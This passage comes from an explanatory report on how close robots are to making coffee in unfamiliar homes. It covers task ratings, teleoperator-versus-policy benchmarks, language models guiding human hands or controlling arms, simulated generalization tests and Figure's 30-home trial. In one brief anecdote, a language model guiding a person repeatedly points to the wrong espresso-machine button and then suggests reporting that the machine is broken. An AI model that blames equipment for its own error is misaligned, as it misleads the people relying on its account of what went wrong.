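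For coffee, the result suggests that a company might be able to teach a skill on a cheap, light robot and then use it on another, instead of starting again whenever it changes its hardware. But the shirt started flat on a table, which is much more predictable than an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Epoch AI's ratings and what has changed

Rivière and Denain reviewed demonstrations like these in February 2026 and rated six household tasks. They considered how reliable and fast the robots were, what they cost, and whether they could cope with new places and objects. Teleoperated robots didn't count. Each task received one of five ratings:

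- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task, and core abilities remain unproven.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the necessary abilities in controlled places, with reasonable reliability.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or role.
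- Production deployment: robots do it commercially, with proven value and acceptable safety and quality.

None of the household tasks reached either of the last two.

| Task | Rating in February 2026 | Main reason | What π0.7 added in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | No robot had made pasta or salad, or learned new recipes from a few examples | Peeling and slicing vegetables; coached use of an air fryer and a toaster |
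| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and no evidence with new plants or places | Nothing directly relevant |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot had combined dishes, storage and surfaces | Following short sequences of instructions in four new kitchens |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had removed a bag from an indoor bin or closed it | Removing a bag from an indoor bin and fitting a new one |
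| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Good results on simple items, but little evidence with new types of clothing | Folding shirts with a robot that had no folding data |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Evidence from new homes, but often not at the first try | Following instructions in two new bedrooms |

The trash entry has the clearest example of a reason that no longer holds. π0.7 can open the cabinet under the sink, take out the bin, remove the old bag and put in a new one. But the full task also includes closing the bag and carrying it to an outdoor bin, and π0.7's test ended with the old bag on the kitchen floor. The rating of "significant limits in lab" therefore still seems right.

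The rating for cooking is now harder to defend, and "significant limits in lab" would probably be a better description. Rivière and Denain pointed out that people had peeled and cut the ingredients for the best cooking robot, and that robots had shown very little use of appliances other than dishwashers. π0.7 has changed both. Learning to use an air fryer from spoken instructions is also a step towards learning new recipes, although it falls well short of making a salad or a plate of pasta.

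Rivière and Denain's more general claim in the review, that models still needed fine-tuning for the best results on harder tasks, also needs revision, because π0.7 matched fine-tuned specialists on several such tasks two months later. Their main conclusion has held up better. They called transfer to new places and objects the main bottleneck and warned readers not to assume it without a test. Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes is evidence of some transfer, but not of a robot ready for ordinary use.

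They didn't rate making coffee. By their definitions, making espresso on a familiar machine would probably count as validated in the lab. Making coffee in an unfamiliar home would be at the early research stage or slightly above it, since robots have demonstrated many parts of the job but not the whole job.

### What to ask about a robot video

The same film can be strong or weak evidence depending on facts that aren't visible in it. Anyone watching a robot make coffee should try to find out the following:

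- Did the robot train on this machine, in this room? Physical Intelligence's robot has opened a lockbox and a door with keys. Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks.
- Who was in control? A teleoperator can sit out of view, and so can a coach who tells the robot what to do next. Rivière and Denain doubted, for example, that the robot in a film of 1X's Neo watering plants was working autonomously.
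- How many attempts were there? Physical Intelligence released films of its robots completing Holson's challenges, but their reliability on those tasks averaged about 52%. An uncut recording is better evidence than a short clip, and Figure has published an hour of a humanoid sorting packages without a break.
- What did people do before the film started, or between attempts? Someone may have filled the water tank, loaded the beans and put the cup within reach. In a demonstration of furniture assembly at Berkeley, a person did all the screwing, and the last plank had special handles for the robot.
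- Is the film running at normal speed? Companies often speed up films of robots tidying bedrooms, sometimes by a factor of ten, so a 30-second clip may show five minutes of work.
- Does the percentage measure finished tasks or partial progress? In π0.7's vegetable-peeling test, a robot could score up to nine points. If it picked up the peeler, peeled half a cucumber and put it in the bowl, it would get four points, or 44%. It could do that every time and never finish peeling a single cucumber.

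## Tests that separate the robot's body from its controller

When a robot fails to make coffee, the fault may lie in its body (its arms, hands, motors and cameras) or in its controller, the software that operates them. Researchers can often find out which by replacing either the body or the controller with a person.

If a person can fill the water tank by teleoperation, the arm and hand are good enough to fill it, because the operator can only send commands that a policy could also have sent. If the policy then fails at the same task, its commands were the problem. With the same task and time limit,

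controller's shortfall ≥ operator's success rate − policy's success rate

Suppose a robot made coffee in 90% of unfamiliar homes when human operators controlled it, and in 30% when its own policy did. A better controller could then raise the policy's success rate by at least 60 percentage points with no change to the arms or hands. The gain might be larger, because operator mistakes could have caused some of the failures under human control.

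In the reverse experiment, a person acts as the AI's body, carrying out instructions that the AI writes after looking at photos. Human hands can make coffee, so a failure points to perception, planning or unclear instructions. A success isn't evidence that the AI can control movement, because the person does that.

Teleoperated training data is already evidence of what a robot's body can do. If people can complete a task by operating the robot remotely, its arms and hands can do that task, at least with the equipment they used.

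### People and policies on the same arm

In March 2026 Positronic Robotics launched PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, which compares how well policies and people control the same robot arm. The arm is a Franka FR3 with a two-fingered gripper, a camera on its wrist and another beside the workspace. It has to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another, one at a time. A typical run has eight items and a four-minute limit.

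| Who or what did the work | Items per hour | Share of items moved | Minutes between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | Not given |
| Person, teleoperating the arm | 330 | 100% | Not given |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 |
| SmolVLA (Hugging Face) | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 |

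People worked about four times as fast with their own hands as when operating the robot remotely, and about five times as fast operating the robot as π0.5 did controlling it. A policy that matched the operator would therefore work at about a quarter of human speed. The factor of four overstates how much the arm and gripper slow the work, because it also includes any speed lost to remote control. The factor of five is better evidence of the policy's limitations, because the operator used the same arm and moved every item.

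*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) gives results from about 995 runs, of which 396 were teleoperated. A scheduler chose the policy for each run at random, and the person who loaded the bin didn't know which one was running, so they couldn't unconsciously arrange the items to suit a favourite. They could intervene only to stop something unsafe. Afterwards, they counted the items in each bin and any that the robot had lost.

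The main score compares the average time per item, counting an item lost for good as 240 seconds. The operator averaged 10.5 seconds and π0.5 averaged 77.7 (95% confidence interval 69 to 87). This sevenfold gap is probably wider than the one in the launch figures partly because lost items count so heavily. π0.5 and GR00T were too close to rank.

Positronic had fine-tuned all four policies on about 13 hours of demonstrations with the same kinds of objects. It used each model's default training settings, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

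The camera's position also mattered. In some runs, the destination bin blocked the camera's view of the bin the robot was picking from. GR00T's completion rate was 22 percentage points lower in those runs, but the same blocked view affected π0.5 much less. GR00T's drop therefore came at least partly from how it used its cameras.

### How a policy can be faster but less reliable

A November 2026 account of the leaderboard gives newer figures. Operators succeeded 94.7% of the time, with 1.83 successes a minute. The best model succeeded 71.2% of the time, with 3.08 successes a minute. OpenAI's general-purpose language model GPT-6 Astra reached 64.1% and 0.45 a minute, and π0.5 reached 55.6% and 1.58 a minute.

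PhAIL's launch post and paper both predate these figures, so they can't confirm them. The figures also fit poorly with the March results. A rate of 1.83 a minute is 110 an hour, a third of the operators' earlier pace, while π0.5 would have become about 50% faster. A change of task or scoring could explain this, so the two sets of figures don't establish a trend.

If they are correct, the best model beat the operators on speed by making far more attempts. Assuming that reliability means the share of attempts that succeeded, we can work out the number of attempts:

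attempts per minute = successes per minute ÷ reliability

The best model made 3.08 ÷ 0.712 = 4.33 attempts a minute, of which 1.25 failed. The operators made 1.93, of which 0.10 failed. Per minute, the model completed 68% more items than the operators but had about twelve times as many failures. That may be acceptable in exchange for the extra speed if a dropped battery lands back in the bin, but it would be far too many failures for a robot handling cups of hot coffee.

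### An AI directing a person's hands

In an informal experiment, someone in London asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model Anthropic released in 2025, to guide them through making coffee in their own flat, which was unfamiliar only to Claude. They played the robot, sending photos from a phone and following the written instructions as literally as they reasonably could.

Claude had trouble finding the kitchen and then identifying what was in it. It mistook a saucepan for a kettle and stopped looking for a real one, which was on a counter it never asked to see. It also mistook a blue Thermos mug for a French press, and cocoa powder for instant coffee, although a jar of instant coffee was right next to the cocoa. It did ask for another photo to check the powder. Later it told the person to light the back burner when the pan was on the front one. The person eventually gave up waiting for Claude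 to notice and moved the pan. The coffee was drinkable, but Claude had left out milk and sugar.

A reader of the account counted three mistakes that Claude couldn't have recovered from without help, and guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes for the job. If such mistakes happen at random at a rate of three every seven minutes, the chance of getting through seven minutes without one is e⁻³, or about 5%. Claude would have a 50% chance of lasting 1.6 minutes. The reader's 95% interval for the 1.6-minute figure runs from 33 seconds to eight minutes, so a single trial gives only a rough estimate.

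The trial had other weaknesses. The person knew where everything was and sometimes helped. They also took a break of several days partway through, and many objects moved in that time. The messages may have caused some of the confusion, since another reader thought Claude meant a different door from the one the person checked. Most importantly, no human guide tried the same job with the same kind of photos. People also find it hard to direct someone else's hands by text, so some of these mistakes might not be unique to AI.

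Other people have repeated the experiment with newer models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview made no real mistakes in a smaller and tidier flat. In 2026, GPT-5.5 guided someone to a cup of coffee in six minutes. Its one plausible failure was forgetting to have the kettle opened before the tap was turned on, though the kitchen was next to the entrance and needed no finding. Another person tried two 2026 Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and reported that both failed badly. One repeatedly pointed to the wrong button on an espresso machine, then suggested reporting to the owner that the machine was broken. (The owner was the person holding the phone.)

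These are single runs in different homes, described by the people who did them, so they can't be used to rank the models. But they suggest that by 2026 a language model could see and plan well enough to make coffee in some easy kitchens if it had human hands, though it could still fail with an unfamiliar espresso machine.

### Language models controlling an arm directly

Researchers can also keep the arm the same and change only the controller. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Claude plays robotics*, using a simulated arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They paused the simulation while each language model worked out its next movement, so slowness didn't count against it. The models still completed just 0 to 5.5% of the tasks. A specialised VLA called MolmoAct scored 86% on the same family of tasks, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s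 Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

Berman and colleagues gave the models a marker that they could move across the image from the gripper's camera to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from 6% to 32%. The arm and the model hadn't changed, so much of the difficulty must have been in judging where things were.

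The researchers also let language models supervise MolmoAct by accepting, changing or replacing its proposed movements. On familiar tasks the combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview in particular overrode too many good proposals. But Mythos Preview also solved a significant share of attempts at three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone. This is probably how a language model could help a coffee robot most, since it might recognise that a policy was about to fail on an unfamiliar machine and try something else.

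GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was much better at controlling an arm directly. It looks at camera images and chooses positions for the gripper, while simpler software works out the joint movements. Understanding Robots reports that in tests by Robocurve, which evaluates robots, the success rate for putting a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at this task, but in only 2 of 20 at fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot. An operator's score on the puzzle piece would help show whether Astra or the arm caused the 18 failures.

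*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several controllers on one real two-armed robot. The study was done for Toloka, a data company that is also a partner in PhAIL. On the harder of two object-selection tests, Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it steered the robot from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When Astra could only choose prepared movements from text descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on the easier test. So a good model can score poorly if its connection to the robot is too restrictive.

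Astra's main weakness is speed. It stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, though part of this delay comes from its connection to the robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real arms. New control software let it adjust the speed of the arms and send several commands at once. Its success rate rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The average cost of running the model fell from about $164 per attempt to $13. Even with these improvements, Astra would be a slow and expensive way to make a cup of coffee.

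The same article covers a test that Artificial Analysis released in November 2026, in which nine language models operated a simulated humanoid. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, and the models wrote code for everything else. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving any packages. But they put no laundry into a washing machine and only five dishes into a rack in 90 trials. Whenever they got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers. The models may be unable to control fingers, or the simulated hands may be poor at grasping. Having a person operate the same simulated robot could help settle the question.

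General models don't clearly outperform specialised ones either. Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot policies. By December 2026, a specialised world-action model from the Chinese company Manifold AI was ahead of OpenAI's entry on the simulated version, according to a promotional article from 环球网, *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). The winning model's average success rate was 36.05%.

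### What an operator's result can't settle

When testing what a robot's body can do, an operator's success is much stronger evidence than an operator's failure. Teleoperation is slow, and most operators can't feel what the robot touches, so they may fail to open a lid even when the robot's hand is capable of it. If PhAIL's November figures are right, a policy worked faster than the operators on the same arm, so their speed wasn't the robot's limit either. Similarly, when a policy only matches the operators, as π0.7 roughly did at folding shirts on unfamiliar arms, both may be well below what the robot could do.

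An operator's success can also be misleading if the operator has better information than the policy. A person standing next to the robot can lean over to see behind a mug, so their success shows that the arm and hand are adequate, but not whether the cameras are. The fairest comparison limits the operator to the robot's own sensors.

Short table-top tasks also put little strain on a robot's body. PhAIL's arm never has to cross a threshold, reach the back of a high cupboard or carry a full mug into another room. Some physical limits appear only with long use, so one good cup of coffee made by an operator wouldn't reveal them. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that 25 of 300 trials in another Robocurve experiment ended because an arm overheated. Reflex, a robot company in Brooklyn, wants its robots' wires to survive at least 20 million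 bends, according to the Hindustan Times.

A better test for coffee would have operators control one robot through the whole job in many unfamiliar homes, relying only on its cameras and other sensors. If several skilled operators all failed at the same cupboard or machine, the robot's body would be the likely cause. Where they succeeded and the policy failed, better software would be enough.

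## Tests with unfamiliar objects, tasks and homes

The published trial closest to a coffee test is probably the one Figure ran in September 2026 in 30 homes its robot had never entered. The robot completed 56% of its attempts, but the tasks involved toys, towels and beds rather than coffee. Simulated tests, in which researchers can change one condition at a time, suggest that current policies do much worse on a new task than on a familiar task in changed surroundings.

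### New tasks in simulated rooms

A visit to a strange kitchen changes several things at once, so if a robot fails there, it is hard to tell whether the room, the objects or the job was the problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LocoManiLab*, separated some of these causes by testing twelve policies on a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1. (Two of the researchers work for Unitree.)

The virtual rooms include kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms, bathrooms and offices. Of the 234 tasks, 102 need a single skill, such as walking somewhere or opening a drawer, and 132 combine two to four skills. The researchers trained each policy on 100 of the tasks, then tested it on those tasks, on new tasks in the same rooms, and on new tasks in new rooms. They also repeated the familiar tasks with visual changes. The strongest changes altered the textures, the lighting, the camera and the robot's colour,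 and added irrelevant objects.

| Condition | Tasks | XR-1 (Xiaomi) | DM0.5 (Dexmal) | π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, familiar rooms | 100 | 80.2% | 77.9% | 67.7% |
| The same, with the strongest visual changes | 100 | 55% | 63% | 56% |
| New tasks, familiar rooms | 123 | 25.2% | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| New tasks, new rooms | 11 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.8% |

XR-1 had the best overall score. Changing how everything looked reduced its success rate by 25 percentage points, while changing the task reduced it by 55, so most of what it had learned was tied to the tasks it was trained on.

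The last row is harder to interpret because the tasks in the new rooms were also new, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the room. It also covers only 11 tasks with ten attempts each. Out of 110 attempts each, XR-1 succeeded 9 times and DM0.5 succeeded 17 times. Both policies succeeded only on the five tasks that combined several skills and failed every attempt at the six single-skill tasks, which should have been easier. Wang and colleagues suggest that demonstrations of longer tasks cover more viewpoints and positions, and so prepare a policy better for new rooms. With so few tasks in each group, the choice of tasks could explain the difference just as well.

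### Clutter, drawers and mug handles

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies fine-tuned on DROID, the public dataset of real robot recordings. Unlike the policies in the previous experiment, these had not practised in the simulator. They controlled a simulated version of the type of arm used in DROID, but the 1,009 virtual rooms, the objects and the look of the simulation were all new to them.

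| Task | Best success rate among the five policies |
|---|---|
| Lift an object surrounded by others | 18.0% |
| Lift an object covered by others | 14.0% |
| Pack objects that others surround | 12.1% |
| Pack objects that others cover | 14.2% |
| Take an object out of a drawer | 0% |
| Pick up an object by the right part | 26.6% |
| Stack blocks with the larger ones below | 0.2% |
| Lift the mug that hides a ball | 0.3% |

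No policy exceeded 30% on any task. The tasks were physically possible, because the researchers kept only scenes that a conventional planner with full knowledge of the simulation could solve. However, the policies had just 20 seconds for most tasks that involved lifting one object, and 33 seconds for the drawer. They could also complete the last task only by luck, because they had no memory of where the ball had been.

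The 30% ceiling applies only to these five general-purpose policies. TiPToP, a planner that uses a vision-language model to identify objects, did nearly twice as well as the best of them at lifting an object surrounded by others, but it too did worse as clutter increased.

With five or more objects close to the target, the policies succeeded less than half as often as with none. Most of the additional failures happened because the robot went for the wrong object. In a full kitchen cupboard, a robot might pick up the cocoa instead of the coffee.

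The drawer result is even more relevant to coffee, since many people keep coffee in a cupboard or drawer. All five policies failed in all 500 scenes. Guru and colleagues think this task may have been too different from the training data, so the failure is not strong evidence that robots in general can't look in drawers.

A robot handing someone a mug should pick it up by the handle, not the rim. When the researchers accepted any grip, success rates roughly doubled, so the policies were often lifting the object by the wrong part. Explicitly telling the policies to use the handle made little difference.

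The policies also tended to fail in the same scenes. In 38 of 1,000 scenes, three of the policies all lifted the surrounded object, compared with about 5 or 6 expected if their successes had been independent. Guru and colleagues suspect that the policies' shared training data caused this overlap, because only about 17% of a sample of DROID recordings had four or more objects near the target. But some scenes are harder than others regardless of training data, so the overlap doesn't establish that the data were responsible.

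Failures were also hard to detect. The researchers showed four vision-language models videos of the attempts and asked them to label each one as a success or one of four kinds of failure. The best model averaged 52% correct. A robot that relied on a model like this to decide when to try again would often decide wrongly.

More varied practice may help. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, let policies practise many tasks at once in the same family of simulated rooms, then tested them on related tasks they had not practised. Performance on the new tasks improved as the number and variety of practice tasks increased. The improvement was larger when the policy learned from a network that judged its actions, as in Recap, than when it only copied its own successful attempts. The espresso experiment didn't test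 whether practising on many coffee machines would help a robot use a new one, but these results are some evidence that it would.

### Familiar tasks in changed conditions

A coffee robot would have trained to make coffee, so ideally the task would be familiar and only the setting new. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from X Square Robot, a Chinese maker of robots and the models that control them, describes a simulated benchmark that comes closer to this situation.

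Four models learned the benchmark's tabletop tasks from about 300 simulated demonstrations per task, recorded in a virtual booth with green walls. When the company tested the models, the best one succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those in training and 34.3% of the time in changed ones. Its average score for progress through the tasks fell less, from 67.3 out of 100 to 56.6, so it often began a task correctly and failed later.

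The averages don't show how much the results varied between tasks. The same model put fruit in a basket 97.5% of the time in familiar conditions and 87.5% of the time in changed ones. Its success rate fell from 90% to zero for putting a cup on a plate, and from 90% to 2.5% for opening a door. A company that demonstrated only the fruit task could truthfully claim that its robot copes with new conditions.

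For the tasks designed to test generalization, including these three, the company varied the background, lighting, objects and layout, as well as the robot's gripper, its cameras and the height of the table. A robot visiting a new home would keep its own gripper and cameras, so changing them may have made these tasks unfairly hard. For tasks that tested precise movement, the company changed only the appearance of the scene, which is much less than would change in a new home.

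Two of the four models, including the top-scoring wall-oss-preview, are X Square Robot's own. The company also wrote the tasks, produced the demonstrations and chose the training settings, which differed between models. Its first place is therefore weak evidence that its model is better than its competitors'. The drop to 34.3% is more convincing, because the company had no obvious reason to make its own model look fragile.

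### How well simulated scores predict real ones

All three groups compared some of their simulated results with those from real robots. Wang and colleagues tested three policies on opening a fridge, carrying a cup from a shelf to a desk, and handling boxes on a conveyor.

| Policy | Average success, simulated | Average success, real |
|---|---|---|
| XR-1 | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 53.3% | 53.3% |
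| Fast-WAM | 50.0% | 46.7% |

The order is the same in both columns, but three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so the orders would match by chance one time in six. On individual tasks, the simulated and real scores differed by up to 35 percentage points, though chance can change a score a lot when there are only ten real attempts per task. The researchers had trained each policy on each of these tasks, so the comparison supports the simulated scores for familiar tasks but doesn't check the fall to 25.2% on new ones.

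Guru and colleagues compared simulation and reality using policies trained on neither setting. In 295 real attempts to lift an object in clutter, five policies ranked in the same order as in simulation, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The correlation between the scores was 0.79, which is less convincing with only five policies. Their simulation is probably better at ranking policies than at predicting how often one will succeed.

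The *X2Real Technical Report* provides the most informative comparison for coffee. It tested one model, trained only on real demonstrations, on eight tasks in both a real booth and a simulated copy. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.74 for success rates and 0.84 for progress. On the five tasks that didn't require much precision, it was at least 0.96 for both.

Even there, the robot behaved differently in simulation than in reality. It put a spoon in a bowl in every real attempt and in 80% of the simulated ones, but the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one typically needed many tries. The robot put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. If the simulated robot put the glasses down badly, their legs could fold, and it hadn't been trained to pick up folded glasses.

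A simulated failure can therefore come from small errors in the simulator rather than a weakness in the policy, especially when a mistake is hard to undo. Inserting a portafilter is more like the task with the glasses than the one with the spoon. None of these real-world comparisons required a robot to pour, heat or brew anything, so we don't know how well the simulators would predict success at those steps.

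### What 100 training homes achieved

Tests in real homes don't depend on a simulator's accuracy, but each attempt takes longer and someone has to tidy up afterwards. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) set the earlier standard for these tests. The company trained the model partly on recordings from about 100 homes, then tested it on wheeled, two-armed robots in homes that weren't in the training data.

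The robot received general instructions, such as to put the dishes in the sink, put items in a drawer, close the cabinets or wipe up a spill, and worked out the individual steps itself. A robot doing these jobs has to recognise many kinds of objects and furniture, but most of the jobs allow fairly large errors, as when a plate can land almost anywhere in a sink.

The company scored average progress through each task, so its scores can't be compared directly with success rates for whole tasks.

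To measure the effect of variety, the company trained versions of the model on data from different numbers of homes. The model performed better in unfamiliar homes as the number of training homes increased. With about 100, it did about as well as a version trained on data from the test homes. By then, being in an unfamiliar home made almost no difference on these tasks, so most of the remaining failures must have had other causes.

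This is encouraging for a coffee robot, but any one type of coffee maker is found in fewer homes than sinks are. Nearly every home has a sink, so 100 homes provide about 100 examples. If one home in ten has a stovetop coffee pot, 100 homes provide only about ten. To see 100 stovetop pots, the company would need to collect data in about 1,000 homes or seek out homes that have one.

### Thirty rented homes

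Figure's trial used stricter scoring. Brett Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing tasks there without any new training. Gulf News reports that the company used the same model for a given task in every home.

The robot received no partial credit, as Леви explains in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, a column on the website of the Russian newspaper Kommersant. To succeed in the living room, it had to put all of the toys, about 15, in a basket. In the other two tasks, it had to fold and put away every towel and make the bed completely, respectively. It succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%.

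Scoring whole tasks makes a big difference to how the results look. Suppose that the living-room success rate was also 56%, and that the robot had the same independent chance of putting away each of the 15 toys. That chance would be

0.56^(1/15) ≈ 0.96

A robot that put away 96% of the toys would score very well under partial credit, even though it left at least one toy on the floor in almost half its attempts. A model that completed 8.3% of its attempts would put away about 85% of the toys, so a small improvement in handling each toy can greatly increase the share of attempts completed.

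For its main comparison, Figure trained an otherwise similar model without Index, its dataset of human video, and that model completed only 8–9% of its attempts. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that both models had the same task-specific data and were otherwise trained the same way. If so, Index was probably responsible for nearly all of the difference in their success rates.

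Accounts of the trial give different baselines. Леви gives 8.3%, while Gulf News and Market Business News give 9%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since 8.3% rounds to 8%. If the baseline model also made 420 attempts, 35 successes would give 8.3%, and 36 would give 8.6%, which rounds to 9%. Or one figure might be an average over the three tasks and the other a share of all attempts. None of the accounts explains the difference, but it hardly affects the conclusion, because the improvement is 47 or 48 percentage points.

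The baseline was weak, however, because it was trained from scratch on only the task-specific data. The comparison is good evidence that Index is better than no pretraining, but it doesn't establish that Index is better than the web data used to pretrain most VLAs.

### How certain the 56% is

Even if nothing about the robot changed, another 420 attempts would probably produce a slightly different number of successes. If the attempts were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would be

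*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.564 ± 1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436/420) = 0.564 ± 0.047

or about 52% to 61%.

But the attempts weren't independent. Figure made 14 attempts per home on average, and a narrow gap beside a bed would make every attempt at that bed harder. So 14 attempts in one home provide less information about homes in general than one attempt in each of 14 homes.

Statisticians describe this similarity with a number, *ρ*, which is 0 if attempts in the same home are no more alike than attempts in different homes, and 1 if they all have the same result. With *m* attempts in each home, the effective number of independent attempts is

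*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

| *ρ* | Effective number of attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 52–61% |
| 0.1 | 183 | 49–64% |
| 0.3 | 86 | 46–67% |
| 1 | 30 | 39–74% |

The table assumes that Figure spread the attempts evenly. The real *ρ* is probably well above 0 and well below 1, because the home affects the robot's chances but doesn't fully determine them. More attempts in the same 30 homes would help only up to a point, while adding homes would always help.

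A wider interval still wouldn't account for how Figure chose the homes. All 30 were rentals in one prosperous region, and rentals may contain less clutter than homes where people live all year. The interval applies only to similar homes, which may be easier or harder to work in than a typical home elsewhere.

The average also combines three quite different tasks, so it doesn't show how often the robot succeeds at any one of them, such as making a bed. If Figure made equal numbers of attempts at each, success rates of 85%, 60% and 24% would produce the same overall result as 56% on all three.

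Adcock also posted four hours of film from the homes. That averages only 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, while a previous film showed two Figure robots together taking almost two minutes to tidy one bedroom. The four-hour film therefore probably doesn't show every attempt at normal speed, so viewers can't use it to check the count of 237.

### What was new to the robot

The robot was trained for each task, but the homes and the objects in them were new to it. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean AI developer forum's summary of the announcement, explains that Figure trained three separate policies, one for each task, from the same pretrained model. The trial was therefore zero-shot for the homes and objects, but not for the tasks.

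Figure had also worked on all three chores before. Its *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes an earlier robot folding towels, *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* covers the living room, and *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* covers making a bed. But according to the Korean summary, Helix 02 relied on data from the places where it would work. The important advance in Helix 2.5 was working without that data.

The robot had to move through rooms it didn't know, find objects and choose where to stand. To make a bed, it had to walk round to the other side and pull the cover from there. In the coffee test, these abilities would help a robot find the kitchen and carry a cup.

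None of the tasks involved an appliance, a liquid or heat. Mistakes also rarely damage toys and towels, so the robot could often try again. Gulf News reports Figure's claim that the robot recovered from mistakes without direct human help. The 56% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of how often the same technology would succeed at making coffee.

### Where simulation and real homes disagree

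WALL-OSS-1.0, a later model from X Square Robot, has a reported success rate of 55.1% on 312 tasks that the evaluators chose. If each task was attempted once, that would be 172 successes, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 61%. The rate is almost the same as Figure's, but Figure repeated three trained tasks in many homes, while the WALL-OSS test covered many tasks. The WALL-OSS result is therefore better evidence of versatility, provided that the tasks weren't too similar to the training data, but weaker evidence that the model could do any one task in 30 different homes.

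| Test | What was new | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5, real homes | Homes and objects | 56% |
| X2Real, simulated | Appearance, and for some tasks objects, layout and parts of the robot | 34.3% |
| LocoManiLab, simulated | Tasks | 25.2% |
| LocoManiLab, simulated | Tasks and rooms | 15.5% |
| MolmoSpaces-CommonSense, simulated | Rooms, objects and the simulator itself | 26.6%, on the easiest of eight tasks |

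In both the simulated and real tests, training on varied data helped, and success in one setting poorly predicted success in another. The order of the first four rows is also consistent with new tasks being harder than new surroundings, although the robots, policies and task difficulty all differed.

The results differ on how hard new tasks are. In simulation, the best policy succeeded in only 25.2% of its attempts at new tasks. For real robots, Ai and colleagues estimated that π0.7 succeeds 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The WALL-OSS figure is about twice the simulated one.

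Part of the difference may come from training. Wang and colleagues had 51.5 hours of simulated demonstrations in total, far less than companies use for real robots, so their policies had fewer related tasks to learn from. Their figures therefore probably underestimate what a policy with more training could do. The researchers also chose in advance which tasks to leave out of training, so they knew those tasks were new. That is hard to be sure of when the training set is huge, as with π0.7 and the air fryer, so the companies' figures may include partly familiar tasks.

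The estimate that applies to coffee depends on the machine. For a robot that has learned to use dozens of pod machines, another one with its lever in a different place is a new object in a familiar task, much like an unfamiliar towel. If the householder has only a stovetop pot, the robot has to take it apart, fill the base with water, add ground coffee and watch the stove, which is a new task for a robot that has only used pods. A robot could therefore succeed in many homes with pod machines and still fail in one with a stovetop pot.

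## Robots in paid use and in home trials

Businesses already pay for robots that pick products, fold towels and pack parcels, in some cases with success rates of about 99%. A few households also pay for robots, but remote operators still do much of the work in homes. None of the robots in this section has a record of making coffee in customers' kitchens.

### Warehouses and factories

Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed robot arm that takes products out of storage pods and puts others into compartments, and it calls a person when it can't handle an item. It handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, according to Rivière and Denain. Based on interviews with roboticists, they estimate that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. At 99%, a robot would fail 100 times in 10,000 picks, and at 99.9%, ten times.

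Amazon has made Vulcan's job much easier than reaching into a stranger's cupboard. The robot works in an area without people, so it can't hit anyone, and it hardly has to move. It also never has to open any item it picks up, such as a jar of coffee.

Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers, appears to work faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes (storage crates) for the logistics company GXO by April 2026, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. GXO pays for the service, so Digit is presumably useful, but its reliability is unclear without a count of its failures.

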